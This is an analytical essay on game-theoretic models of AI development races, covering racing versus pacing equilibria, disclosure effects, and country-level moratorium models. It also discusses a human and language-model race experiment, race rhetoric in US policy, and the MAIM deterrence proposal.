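Models of AI competition are recent enough that their readers can still act on them, whereas historians of the ABM Treaty have to work out from old records who had read which argument. The models differ in who the players are, how much a disaster would harm them and how much they can see of one another. These assumptions determine whether the result looks like a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or neither.

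### Knowing a rival's capabilities

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* credits as the first formal model of a race to the bottom on AI safety. In the model, teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down, so a weaker team can win by taking more risk. This competition leads the teams to neglect safety. Surprisingly, the danger can grow when the teams know more about each other's progress.

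A simplified version with two teams shows why. Each team has an ability between 0 and 1, drawn at random with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team whose ability minus safety level is higher wins, and its AI then works safely with probability *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, while losing and disaster are both worth 0.

Suppose neither team knows its own ability or the other's. If both choose the same safety level *s*, each wins half the time. A team that raises its safety level by a small amount *x* lowers its chance of winning by about *x*. It gains about *x*/2 because its wins are safer, and loses about *sx* because it wins less often. The two effects balance when *s* is one half, so in equilibrium the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

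Now suppose that a public test reveals both abilities, and the stronger team leads by 0.1. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it has no reason to take any precautions. The stronger team can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead (assuming it wins ties). It therefore chooses 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. If its lead were 0.8, the risk would be 20 per cent. But the average lead is one third, so publishing the test results raises the average risk from 50 to 67 per cent.

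More teams also increase the danger. If three teams compete without knowing any team's ability, each wins a third of the time, and the same reasoning gives a safety level of one third and a 67 per cent risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses the same subject. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the developers in both papers make their decisions once and for all, and the incentive to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety.

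The test results in this example show the teams who is ahead, whereas an equilibrium analysis would show them how their choices interact. If both teams had already chosen a safety level of one half, a paper containing only the model would give neither a reason to change. Armstrong and colleagues' result is therefore a warning about disclosing capabilities, and it does not imply that publishing the theory is dangerous.

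### A race that firms can slow at any time

A developer that decides only once cannot respond if its rival slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two profit-maximising firms can change speed at any moment. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

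There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a probability of disaster per unit of time, which stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the hazard immediately, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

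Until then, each extra unit of a firm's capability raises its profit at rate *α*, and each extra unit of its rival's lowers it at the smaller rate *β*. Development costs nothing. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance at speed *g*, which keeps the risk at zero.

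Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the "effective hazard", *λ*. This is the constant hazard that would make permanent racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise over time.

| Effective hazard | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| *λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing and pacing |
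| *λ* > (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), is how much faster each firm's profit grows if both race instead of pacing. It is positive because a firm's own progress helps it more than its rival's hurts it. Racing together is worth the danger only if the hazard is below this cutoff. The higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is larger because its rival keeps advancing. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, slowing down is worthwhile for a firm if its rival also slows down, but not if its rival keeps racing.

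In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The next table applies these numbers to three hazards. It shows each firm's expected payoff over the whole future, per unit of its current profit, if the two start level at the threshold.

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
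| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

In the first row, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Telling them about the equilibrium would give them no reason to seek an agreement. A regulator might still object, because a disaster costs these firms only their own profits, even if it harms everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to others would find it easier to pace.

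The second row resembles the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh calculate one case with this hazard in which a firm starts at the threshold with a small lead over a rival that never slows. The firm's expected payoff per unit of its initial profit is 0.3448 if it races throughout, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again. The loss from slowing down is only about 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to rule it out against such a rival.

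The firms can also support pacing with a threat. Each paces as long as the other does, and if either departs from the plan, both race forever. The threat is credible because mutual racing is itself an equilibrium. This arrangement works if the hazard can never rise above the upper cutoff and, at every stage, each firm would rather pace together than race together.

Greater danger, more patient firms and faster progress in safety all favour pacing. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.3, and safety research speeds up so that *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing becomes an equilibrium alongside racing, which was previously the only one. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard instead rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, some racing equilibria remain even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

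The leader's choice also depends on where capabilities start. If they are already far above the threshold, the leader races even under the pacing pattern, because waiting for safety would take too long and the leader would still face the danger in the meantime. A forecast of pacing could therefore be correct for firms that read it early but wrong for the same firms a few years later.

Shortly after the head of one AI company publicly called for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh asked when firms would do so without government intervention. Their answer depends on the firms' true hazard and how they value future profits. Nobody knows either for real companies, so the theorem does not predict what those companies will do. A company that believes the hazard is 0.3 and one that believes it is 0.9 could accept the same proof and draw opposite conclusions.

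### Hidden progress

In the model so far, each firm can see exactly how far the other has got. In practice, a company may have more capable systems than it has released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly starts to race can build a lead during the delay, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then races too.

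With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, their formula implies that the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. If a unit is a year, that is a little over seven months, and with a hazard of 0.6 the limit falls to about a month. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, no delay is short enough, and if it is above the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing however long the delay. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in every case.

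Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. This is advice to firms, but a regulator could also use it as a reason to require disclosure.

This result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about capabilities increases danger, but the models differ in what developers can do with the information. In the simplified version of the 2016 model, teams learn their positions before making a single decision, and a team with a narrow lead works out how many precautions it must drop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to what it learns, and the prospect of a response deters its rival from racing. A disclosure rule might therefore be harmful in the final stage of a race and helpful in a long competition. Neither result depends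 on whether anyone has published the model.

### Governments that fear losing control

Other models treat countries as the players. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two countries each choose once between racing to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant area) and pausing to make it as safe as possible. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. The paper bases this figure on surveys of AI researchers but describes such estimates as very uncertain.

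A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries suffer a loss of *C*. This loss can exceed the value of winning, which Armstrong and colleagues did not allow. The variable *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology. When *σ* is low, a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

The paper's formulas give the following results for two countries with equal capabilities.

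| Payoff to a country that loses safely | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Both pausing is an equilibrium if *C* is at least | Both racing is an equilibrium unless *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be 1.2 times as bad as winning safely would be good. In the first row, racing is the only equilibrium. In the other two, racing and pausing are both equilibria. A government that became less sure of the technology, or less afraid of coming second, could therefore find a pause worth considering even if it still thought losing control would be just as bad.

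When one country is ahead, the outcome can be that it pauses while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, *W* and *C* are both 1, and *σ* is 0.2. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The other country races, which raises its chance of winning from 20 to about 35 per cent and its expected payoff, after allowing for the risk, from 0.20 to 0.24. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls this outcome "Subversion". Publishing an appeal for mutual trust would not help here, because the country behind would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause.

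Governments act on how much harm they believe a catastrophe would do, and the paper argues that this perceived harm is rising. Its evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures; a poll that year in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction; and the AI safety institutes that governments have since set up. It concludes that a moratorium serving each country's own interest may be closer than people assume. The paper both argues for a policy and makes a cautious forecast.

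The forecast is the weaker part. In the model, *C* is a ratio between the harm of losing control and the value of winning. News that superintelligence would be more powerful than governments had thought could double both and leave *C* unchanged. Opinion polls and open letters also do not measure what a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter. Readers may want to discount the forecast for that reason, but they can check the formulas themselves.

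Katzke and Futerman reached a similar position through a different argument. According to the summary in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they argue that a race increases the danger of both great-power war and losing control, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. They call the situation a trust dilemma, which corresponds to the range in the table where both outcomes are equilibria. As in the stag hunt, their advice to hold back is sound for one government only if it has enough reason to expect the other to hold back too.

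*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2026 RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in a single model. The model includes the returns countries earn on their investment along the way, and their beliefs about costs and about when the technology will arrive. Including beliefs makes the model more useful for thinking about publication, because a new estimate of costs or arrival dates could move governments from one game to the other.

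### What a risk estimate and a forecast would each change

The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is simple enough that a reader can calculate both effects by hand. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a company forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moves it 1.5 steps. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which the two share if they tie.

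A winner that made unsafe choices also risks a setback, in which it loses everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is *p* if the winner always chose the unsafe option and proportionally lower if it did so only some of the time. A company that loses the race keeps its earnings. Unlike the disasters in the other models, a setback does not harm the rival.

Suppose each company must either always be safe or always be unsafe. Two safe companies expect to earn 59 each, and two unsafe ones expect 68(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the probability of a setback. If a safe company faces an unsafe one, the safe company earns 0.6 per round and no prize, for a total of 5.4. The unsafe company earns 2.4 per round and the whole prize, for a total of 121.6, but keeps this total only with probability 1 − *p*.

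| A company's own choice | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6(1 − *p*) | 68(1 − *p*) |

Mutual safety is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be about 0.515 or more. Mutual unsafe development is an equilibrium if 68(1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which requires *p* to be about 0.921 or less. Between these values, both are equilibria.

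At *p* = 0.6, a company that is always unsafe expects 48.64 against a safe rival and 27.2 against an unsafe one. By the threshold formula for the stag hunt, safety is then the better choice if the company thinks its rival will be safe with a probability of at least 21.8/32.16, or about 68 per cent. For other values of *p* between the two limits, the required probability is

(62.6 − 68*p*) / (53.6*p*).

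A published risk estimate changes *p*, and with it the payoffs that the companies believe they face.

| Published estimate of *p* | How likely the rival must be to choose safety |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Unsafe development is better even if the rival is certain to be safe |
| 0.6 | 68% |
| 0.7 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.95 | Safety is better whatever the rival does |

A published forecast of a rival's behavior changes only a company's estimate of how likely the rival is to be safe, not the payoffs. Suppose both companies believe that *p* is 0.6, and A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will be safe. A expects a payoff of 37.6 from safe development and 40.1 from unsafe development, so it chooses unsafe development. If a credible forecast raises A's estimate to 75 per cent, A expects 45.6 from safe development and 43.3 from unsafe development, so it switches to safe development.

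A study that raised the estimate of *p* to 0.7 would have the same effect even if A's opinion of B did not change, because A would then require only a 40 per cent chance that B will be safe, and it already puts that chance at 60 per cent. The study would probably change A's opinion of B too, since A could expect B to read it. But if *p* were 0.5, no forecast of B's behaviour could persuade A to be safe. Even if B were certain to be safe, A would expect 60.8 from unsafe development and 59 from safe development.

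### When companies can respond to each other

These results depend on allowing only two strategies. Suppose the race lasts exactly nine rounds and B is always safe. A could choose the unsafe option once, in the first round, and be safe from then on. It would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even at *p* = 0.6, its risk of a setback would be only one ninth of 60 per cent, or about 7 per cent. Its expected payoff would be about 103 instead of 59.

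An economist who published the two-strategy table could truthfully say that mutual safety was an equilibrium of her model, but a company that noticed the trick would still have a good reason to depart from mutual safety. The prediction fails Nash's test because she left out an action available to the players.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with a safe choice and the other with an unsafe one. With these strategies available, it is not an equilibrium for both companies to be safe unconditionally at any of the experiment's three maximum risks. At 10 and 60 per cent, the only symmetric equilibria among the four strategies involve unsafe development from the start. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both companies to start safe and then copy each other, which keeps both safe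 throughout. A company using this strategy against an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind, and so avoids a 90 per cent chance of losing everything.

At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, then, a policymaker could hope that trust might be enough based on the smaller model, but not the larger one. A reader who saw only one of them could easily mistake a result that depends on which strategies the model includes for a fact about the industry.

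### How people played the race

The researchers then had people play the game online in pairs, with the maximum risk set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The prize was worth £2.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports what an evolutionary version of the four-strategy model predicts when players mostly copy whoever earns more. The table compares those predictions with the choices 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

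| Maximum risk | Participants | Predicted share of unsafe choices | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model predicts that unsafe choices will fall sharply as the risk rises from 60 to 90 per cent, but no such drop occurred. The difference in this preregistered comparison was not statistically significant. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common at 10 per cent than at the two higher risks. But the researchers added the 10 per cent condition later, and about 69 per cent of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent condition. Some of the difference could therefore reflect who took part, although a separate analysis that controlled for nationality found no clear effect of nationality.

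A version of the model with much more random behaviour fits the results better, largely because it makes weaker predictions about what participants will do. Payoffs have so little influence in this version that a player copies someone who earns 50 more than they do only about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone who earns the same.

Participants responded to each other. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, after adjusting for the player's own last choice and position. Willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict unsafe choices. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen the safe option, those further behind were more likely to choose the unsafe one, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis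 also included each player's first choice. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against interpreting the associations as causal.

If people tend to answer unsafe choices with unsafe choices, a published forecast that a rival will cut corners could be dangerous. The experiment did not test this, because participants learned the rules and the maximum risk but received no equilibrium analysis or forecast of their opponent's choices. The lack of a difference between 60 and 90 per cent also does not show that developers would ignore a published risk estimate, since the participants had no earlier estimate to revise and little money at stake.

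### How language models played it

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game and compared 420 of their records, 60 from each of seven models, with 340 from the human participants. The next table shows the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
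| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Players with similar averages can still behave differently. Pham and colleagues grouped the records by sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. The human players used all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three mostly safe ones. The models also differed in how they reacted to risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose the unsafe option every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and 54 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent, while GPT-5-nano chose it between 12 and 15 per cent of the time at every level.

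Instructions could affect the models' choices more than the game did. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing was cautious or fond of risk. Switching from the most to the least cautious description raised the share of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three, four and five players, neither of the two models tested became steadily more or less safe as the number of players grew. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these races are weak evidence for or against the prediction that more developers make a race more dangerous.

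It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues asked another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions. It was right 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 per cent when updating the state of the race and 17 per cent when calculating expected payoffs. These scores show that a player can repeat the rules of a game without being able to work out its best response, but they may not apply to the seven models in the table, some of which are much more capable.

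The nearest thing to publication in the study was a "decision card", which listed how each combination of choices would affect the player's immediate payoff, progress and risk. The share of unsafe choices was 60.8 per cent in 30 races with the card and 52.0 per cent in 30 races without it, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Average earnings barely changed. The card saved players some arithmetic, but it included no equilibrium, no estimate of what the opponent would do and no explanation of how the choices would add up over a whole race. It might have drawn attention to the immediate rewards of unsafe development, which a full analysis would have weighed against the risk at the end.

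## How analyses of the AI race have been used and disputed

Nobody has run an experiment in which some real AI developers or governments read an analysis of the race and others do not, so to judge whether an analysis affected them, a researcher has to estimate what they would have done without it. The philosopher van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, proposes measuring a publication's effect by how far it moves events from that baseline. The effect depends on who hears of the publication, whether they believe it, and whether it bears on a decision they face. A forecast about two AI companies might therefore have more effect if a few dozen of their managers read it than if it reached millions of people with no say in the companies' decisions.

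### Could talk of a race start one?

The concern goes back at least to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which considers the risks of describing AI as a race as well as those of an actual race. They accepted that the language partly reflected real events, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. *Killer Apps* (2019), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the idea of an AI arms race mistaken and warned that it created new dangers. In a review of writing about an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found similar complaints. Critics say the phrase exaggerates China's abilities, helps technology and defence companies, and encourages a self-reinforcing military build-up.

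*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, warns that whether the idea of an arms race is accurate matters less than its potential to be self-fulfilling.

In the stag hunt, speeches and articles about a race could cause one by making A less than two-thirds confident that B will pace. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would not affect whether the developers race.

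Talk of a race could still speed it up for a time, even if only one outcome is stable. Suppose two developers, A and B, each set their speed at 2 plus half the speed they expect of their rival, so that both settle at 4. If an alarming report convinces A that B is moving at 8, A speeds up to 6. B sees this and speeds up to 5, A then slows to 4.5, and both gradually return to 4. By then, either developer may have released a system it had not finished testing. Talk of a race could also change the rules, for instance by persuading legislators to drop safety requirements.

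### The reply that the incentives are real

Some writers think the competition would exist whether or not anyone described it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, limited only by money and physical resources. If he is right, not talking about the race would only make it harder to understand.

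Critics of the race story often accept that some of the competition is real. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the contest between the two countries largely a fiction, but adds that companies based mainly in the United States really are racing each other. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project, considers competition between nations inevitable. According to the Bennett School's summary of her view, calling it an arms race still does harm by encouraging nationalism and reducing opportunities to cooperate. This is consistent with the example of the two speeds, in which the developers would compete anyway but an exaggerated report makes them go faster.

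Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it into doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives some evidence for this view. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading applications through industry and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people.

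A government could leave a secret project out of a public plan, so its omission proves little. It is harder to explain away Transformer's other observation, that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state effort to build AGI on the American model would require. Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. All this suggests that a race between the governments could still be prevented, though it cannot show what China would do if the United States slowed down.

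In the summer of 2025, the White House released an AI Action Plan that opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer also reports that Samm Sacks, an American researcher then at a conference in Shanghai, recalled a Chinese participant saying that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one unnamed person's opinion, reported secondhand, but it describes the effect the critics fear, in which an American document weakens the position of the Chinese officials and researchers most inclined to hold back.

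### Race arguments in Washington

Transformer's investigation draws on a study of how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing ran a website warning that it would help China take the lead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI war". When the Trump administration sought comments on its AI plans, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal.

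These records show who made the argument, what they wanted and sometimes what they stood to gain, but they provide much less evidence about whether the argument worked. Transformer writes only that a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations "appear to have shaped" the Biden administration's thinking.

The best case for influence concerns export controls on computer chips. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the US government introduced sweeping controls on both chips and the equipment. Transformer cites a report in *Wired* that traced the work on these controls to several officials with links to a Washington research centre and the White House science office, one of whom had worked at the commission. These officials could have carried the recommendation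 into government, but a president who already wanted to restrict China might have hired them for that reason. Transformer has no White House document comparable to the memo from the Boston school reform, in which the superintendent used the economists' reasoning.

The argument has failed in other episodes. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun a huge AGI project and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

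The two most recent administrations also drew opposite conclusions from the same premise. Biden's officials wanted to win the race by keeping advanced chips from China. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wanted to win it by making the world, including China, depend on American chips. Since the premise fits either policy, it cannot alone explain why a government chose one. Officials may have used it as a respectable defense of choices they made for other reasons. Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war who contributed to the Cambridge essays, makes the related point that domestic pressure often drove governments in earlier contests as much as any real need did.

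Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organisations and a fellowship scheme mentioned in its article. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, also co-wrote the study behind the article, so the warning and the study are not independent. The advertisements and testimony are public, however, so anyone can check them.

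Almost none of this material is an equilibrium analysis. Wang's advertisement contained no payoffs, and a senator could believe it without knowing any game theory. So even good evidence that race slogans influenced Washington would show little about the effect of publishing a game-theoretic model.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Developers are building AI as fast as they can, but that does not show that racing is their best strategy. They may have misjudged the risk, or each may be racing only because it expects the others to. The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI is not an arms race, and Rendall and colleagues cite her article to support their warning about losing control of AI. In 2026 the dispute focused more explicitly on payoffs, and online writers argued that people had chosen the wrong game to model the race.

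Suppose two governments can each build superintelligence or hold off. If neither builds it, both get 0. If both build it, each is equally likely to finish first. The government that finishes first loses control of its system with probability *p*, in which case both get −9. Otherwise it gets 1 and its rival gets −1.

A government that builds alone expects a payoff of (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*. This is positive only if *p* is below 10 per cent, in which case building is the dominant strategy and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10 per cent, each government would rather hold off if the other does, and the game is a stag hunt. In general, if a catastrophe is *D* times as bad as winning is good, the threshold between the two games is *p* = 1/(1 + *D*).

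| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with how good winning is | Risk above which the game is a stag hunt |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

People who say "if we don't build it, China will" are usually worried about losing. This formula does not include the loser's payoff, because a government cannot lose to a rival that holds off. But fear of losing still makes holding off alone worse. The next table keeps the risk at 20 per cent and a catastrophe at −9, and uses the stag hunt formula to show how sure a government must be that its rival will hold off.

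| Payoff from losing to a safe winner | Confidence needed to hold off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| −1 | 44% |
| −5 | 71% |
| −9 | 80% |

A government that thinks losing the race would be as bad as a catastrophe can still accept a mutual halt, but it will want very good evidence that its rival has stopped. In this model, inspections matter more to a treaty than penalties do.

The model's weakest assumption is that nobody builds anything during a halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes instead that a country that pauses to work on safety can still win later. Both countries then have to consider who will come second, and fear of losing can remove the peaceful equilibrium. This second model is better if governments are discussing a slower contest rather than a lasting halt.

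Writers also disagree about how much winning is worth. Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last, and reports that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If a lead is worth a quarter as much as in the example, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes about 3 per cent instead of 10. But Rendall and colleagues describe how AI that improves itself could turn a short lead into a decisive one. They also cite writers who doubt this, either because rivals would find countermeasures or because spies would soon close the gap. A few months' lead may be worth very little or almost everything, and it is impossible to tell which from how quickly ordinary products have caught up.

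Two governments that both build AI as fast as possible could be in a prisoner's dilemma or at the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, so neither can tell from the other's behaviour which game they are in. The payoffs also depend on what each government's leaders believe. If A's leaders think the risk is 5 per cent and B's think it is 20, A will build regardless of what B does, and B, knowing this, will build too. In that case, an article that convinces only B that the game is a stag hunt will not change what either government does.

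### A deterrent that may or may not exist

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offered a different analysis in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Schmidt and Wang also appear in Transformer's account. The paper argues that a country bidding for dominance through AI would face sabotage from rivals who would consider its success too dangerous to allow, and that knowing this should deter it. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

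The paper describes MAIM as the situation the great powers are already in and recommends steps to make it more stable. These claims need different evidence. The description is true only if governments now hold back partly because they fear sabotage. The recommendation could be sound even if no government has yet thought about it.

No country has made an open bid for dominance, but that alone doesn't confirm the description. China might be holding back because it fears sabotage, or because, as Transformer's evidence suggests, its leaders are more interested in factories than in superintelligence. Internal papers in which officials weighed the threat of sabotage would help distinguish between these explanations.

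The threat also has to depend on what a country does. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a developer gets 5 by racing alone and 4 if both pace. Suppose these are now governments, and that sabotage leaves its victim with 1. If the rival detects and stops a race with probability *q*, racing alone is worth 5 − 4*q*, so a government does better to pace once *q* is above one quarter. Now suppose the rival also attacks projects that are keeping to a safe pace, by mistake, with probability *f*. Pacing is then worth only 4 − 3*f*, and it is the better choice only if

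*q* > (1 + 3*f*)/4.

If mistakes occur 20 per cent of the time, *q* must exceed 40 per cent. If the rival cannot tell the two kinds of project apart at all, *q* equals *f*. Racing is then always at least as good as pacing, and the threat does not deter it.

Critics concentrated on this problem. An August 2025 article in AI Frontiers, an online publication, argued that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumed. Rendall and colleagues, writing about the balance of power in general, give reasons to agree. They argue that AI systems can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that tests of their capabilities are often inaccurate. They also fear that governments worried about a sudden shift in power would act too quickly in a crisis. A reply to the critics appeared in AI Frontiers that September under the title *AI Deterrence Is Our Best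 Option*, which is a claim about what governments should choose, not what they already do.

Publication could affect this analysis more than most, because deterrence works through beliefs. A government that had never considered sabotage might read the paper, take the threat seriously and hold back, which would make the description more accurate than it was before publication. Another government might read it and hide its work better, which would lower *q* and weaken the deterrent.

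### Crisis scenarios and expectations of cooperation

One small experiment, with 42 members of an online chat group, tested whether imagining an AI conflict makes people expect more conflict. About half first read a story in which they were the American president, China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly self-improving AI, and advisers unanimously recommended an attack. These participants had to say whether they would order the attack. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years.

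| Outcome | Without the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Inspections of each other's AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a joint international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher among people who had read the story, and a simple test that combined them gave a p-value of 0.040. This is the opposite of what the self-fulfilling claim would suggest. Perhaps reading about a vivid crisis makes people think governments will want to avoid one.

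The result is fragile. Each person answered all four questions, and someone who is hopeful about one kind of cooperation is likely to be hopeful about the others, so the four differences are not independent evidence. If the test treated them as independent, it overstated how unlikely the result was to arise by chance. With about 21 people in each group, a few optimists could also have produced much of the gap.

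The experiment measured opinions about the next century among people with no power over either country. A president could believe that cooperation will probably come one day and still strike first today. Among those who read the story, 38 per cent, or about eight people, ordered the attack. The story was also not an equilibrium analysis, so the experiment did not test the effect of reading one.

### The call for pacing

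In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on developers to pace their work. According to Transformer, he had drawn a different lesson from international competition in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly while denying their rivals advanced chips.

Trump believed that month that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues quote him insisting that the United States led China and would stay ahead. Both men could accept that companies and countries are competing, but they disagreed about how to respond and, to some extent, about what a lead is worth.

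Fudenberg and Koh published their model of racing and pacing shortly after Amodei's appeal, so the model cannot have caused the appeal. In this case, the public debate seems to have prompted the analysis. The model may still affect what developers do next, but only evidence from their later decisions could show that.

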